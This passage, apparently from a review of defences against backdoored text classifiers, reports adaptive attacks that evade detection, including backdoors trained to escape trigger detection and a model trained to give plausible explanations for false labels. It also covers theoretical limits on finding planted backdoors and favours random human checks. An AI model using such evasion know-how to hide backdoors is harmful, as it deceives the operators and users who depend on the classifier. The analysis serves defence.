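Researchers often test a defence against standard backdoors that were not designed to evade it. A real attacker could read about the defence first and design a backdoor to evade it, and some defences then fail badly. When Khilar trained backdoors to avoid detection, the detection method no longer identified the trigger in either of the two designs tested, and the backdoors worked as well as before. Liu and Zou trained a model to give plausible explanations for its false labels. When the check's threshold was set to flag 10 per cent of clean texts, it missed 69 to 92 per cent of the attacks. A version that needs more computation, which prompts the model to quote its evidence and then classifies the quotations separately, missed 46 to 63 per cent.

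CLIBE did better. Zeng and colleagues designed three kinds of attack to evade it, and none was effective, though an outsider with more time might find a better one.

Detection may also have a theoretical limit. Khilar cites mathematical results showing that, for certain kinds of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. Those results don't directly cover attacks that train the model on poisoned examples, such as RIPPLES and NeuBA.

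Published tests also tend to include a far higher share of poisoned models than a model hub probably does, and to use those models without further training. An operator's fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor or change the signs that a scanner looks for. Random human checks, such as re-marking essays or reviewing a sample of discarded documents, avoid this uncertainty because they compare the classifier's decisions with a person's, whatever the weights contain.
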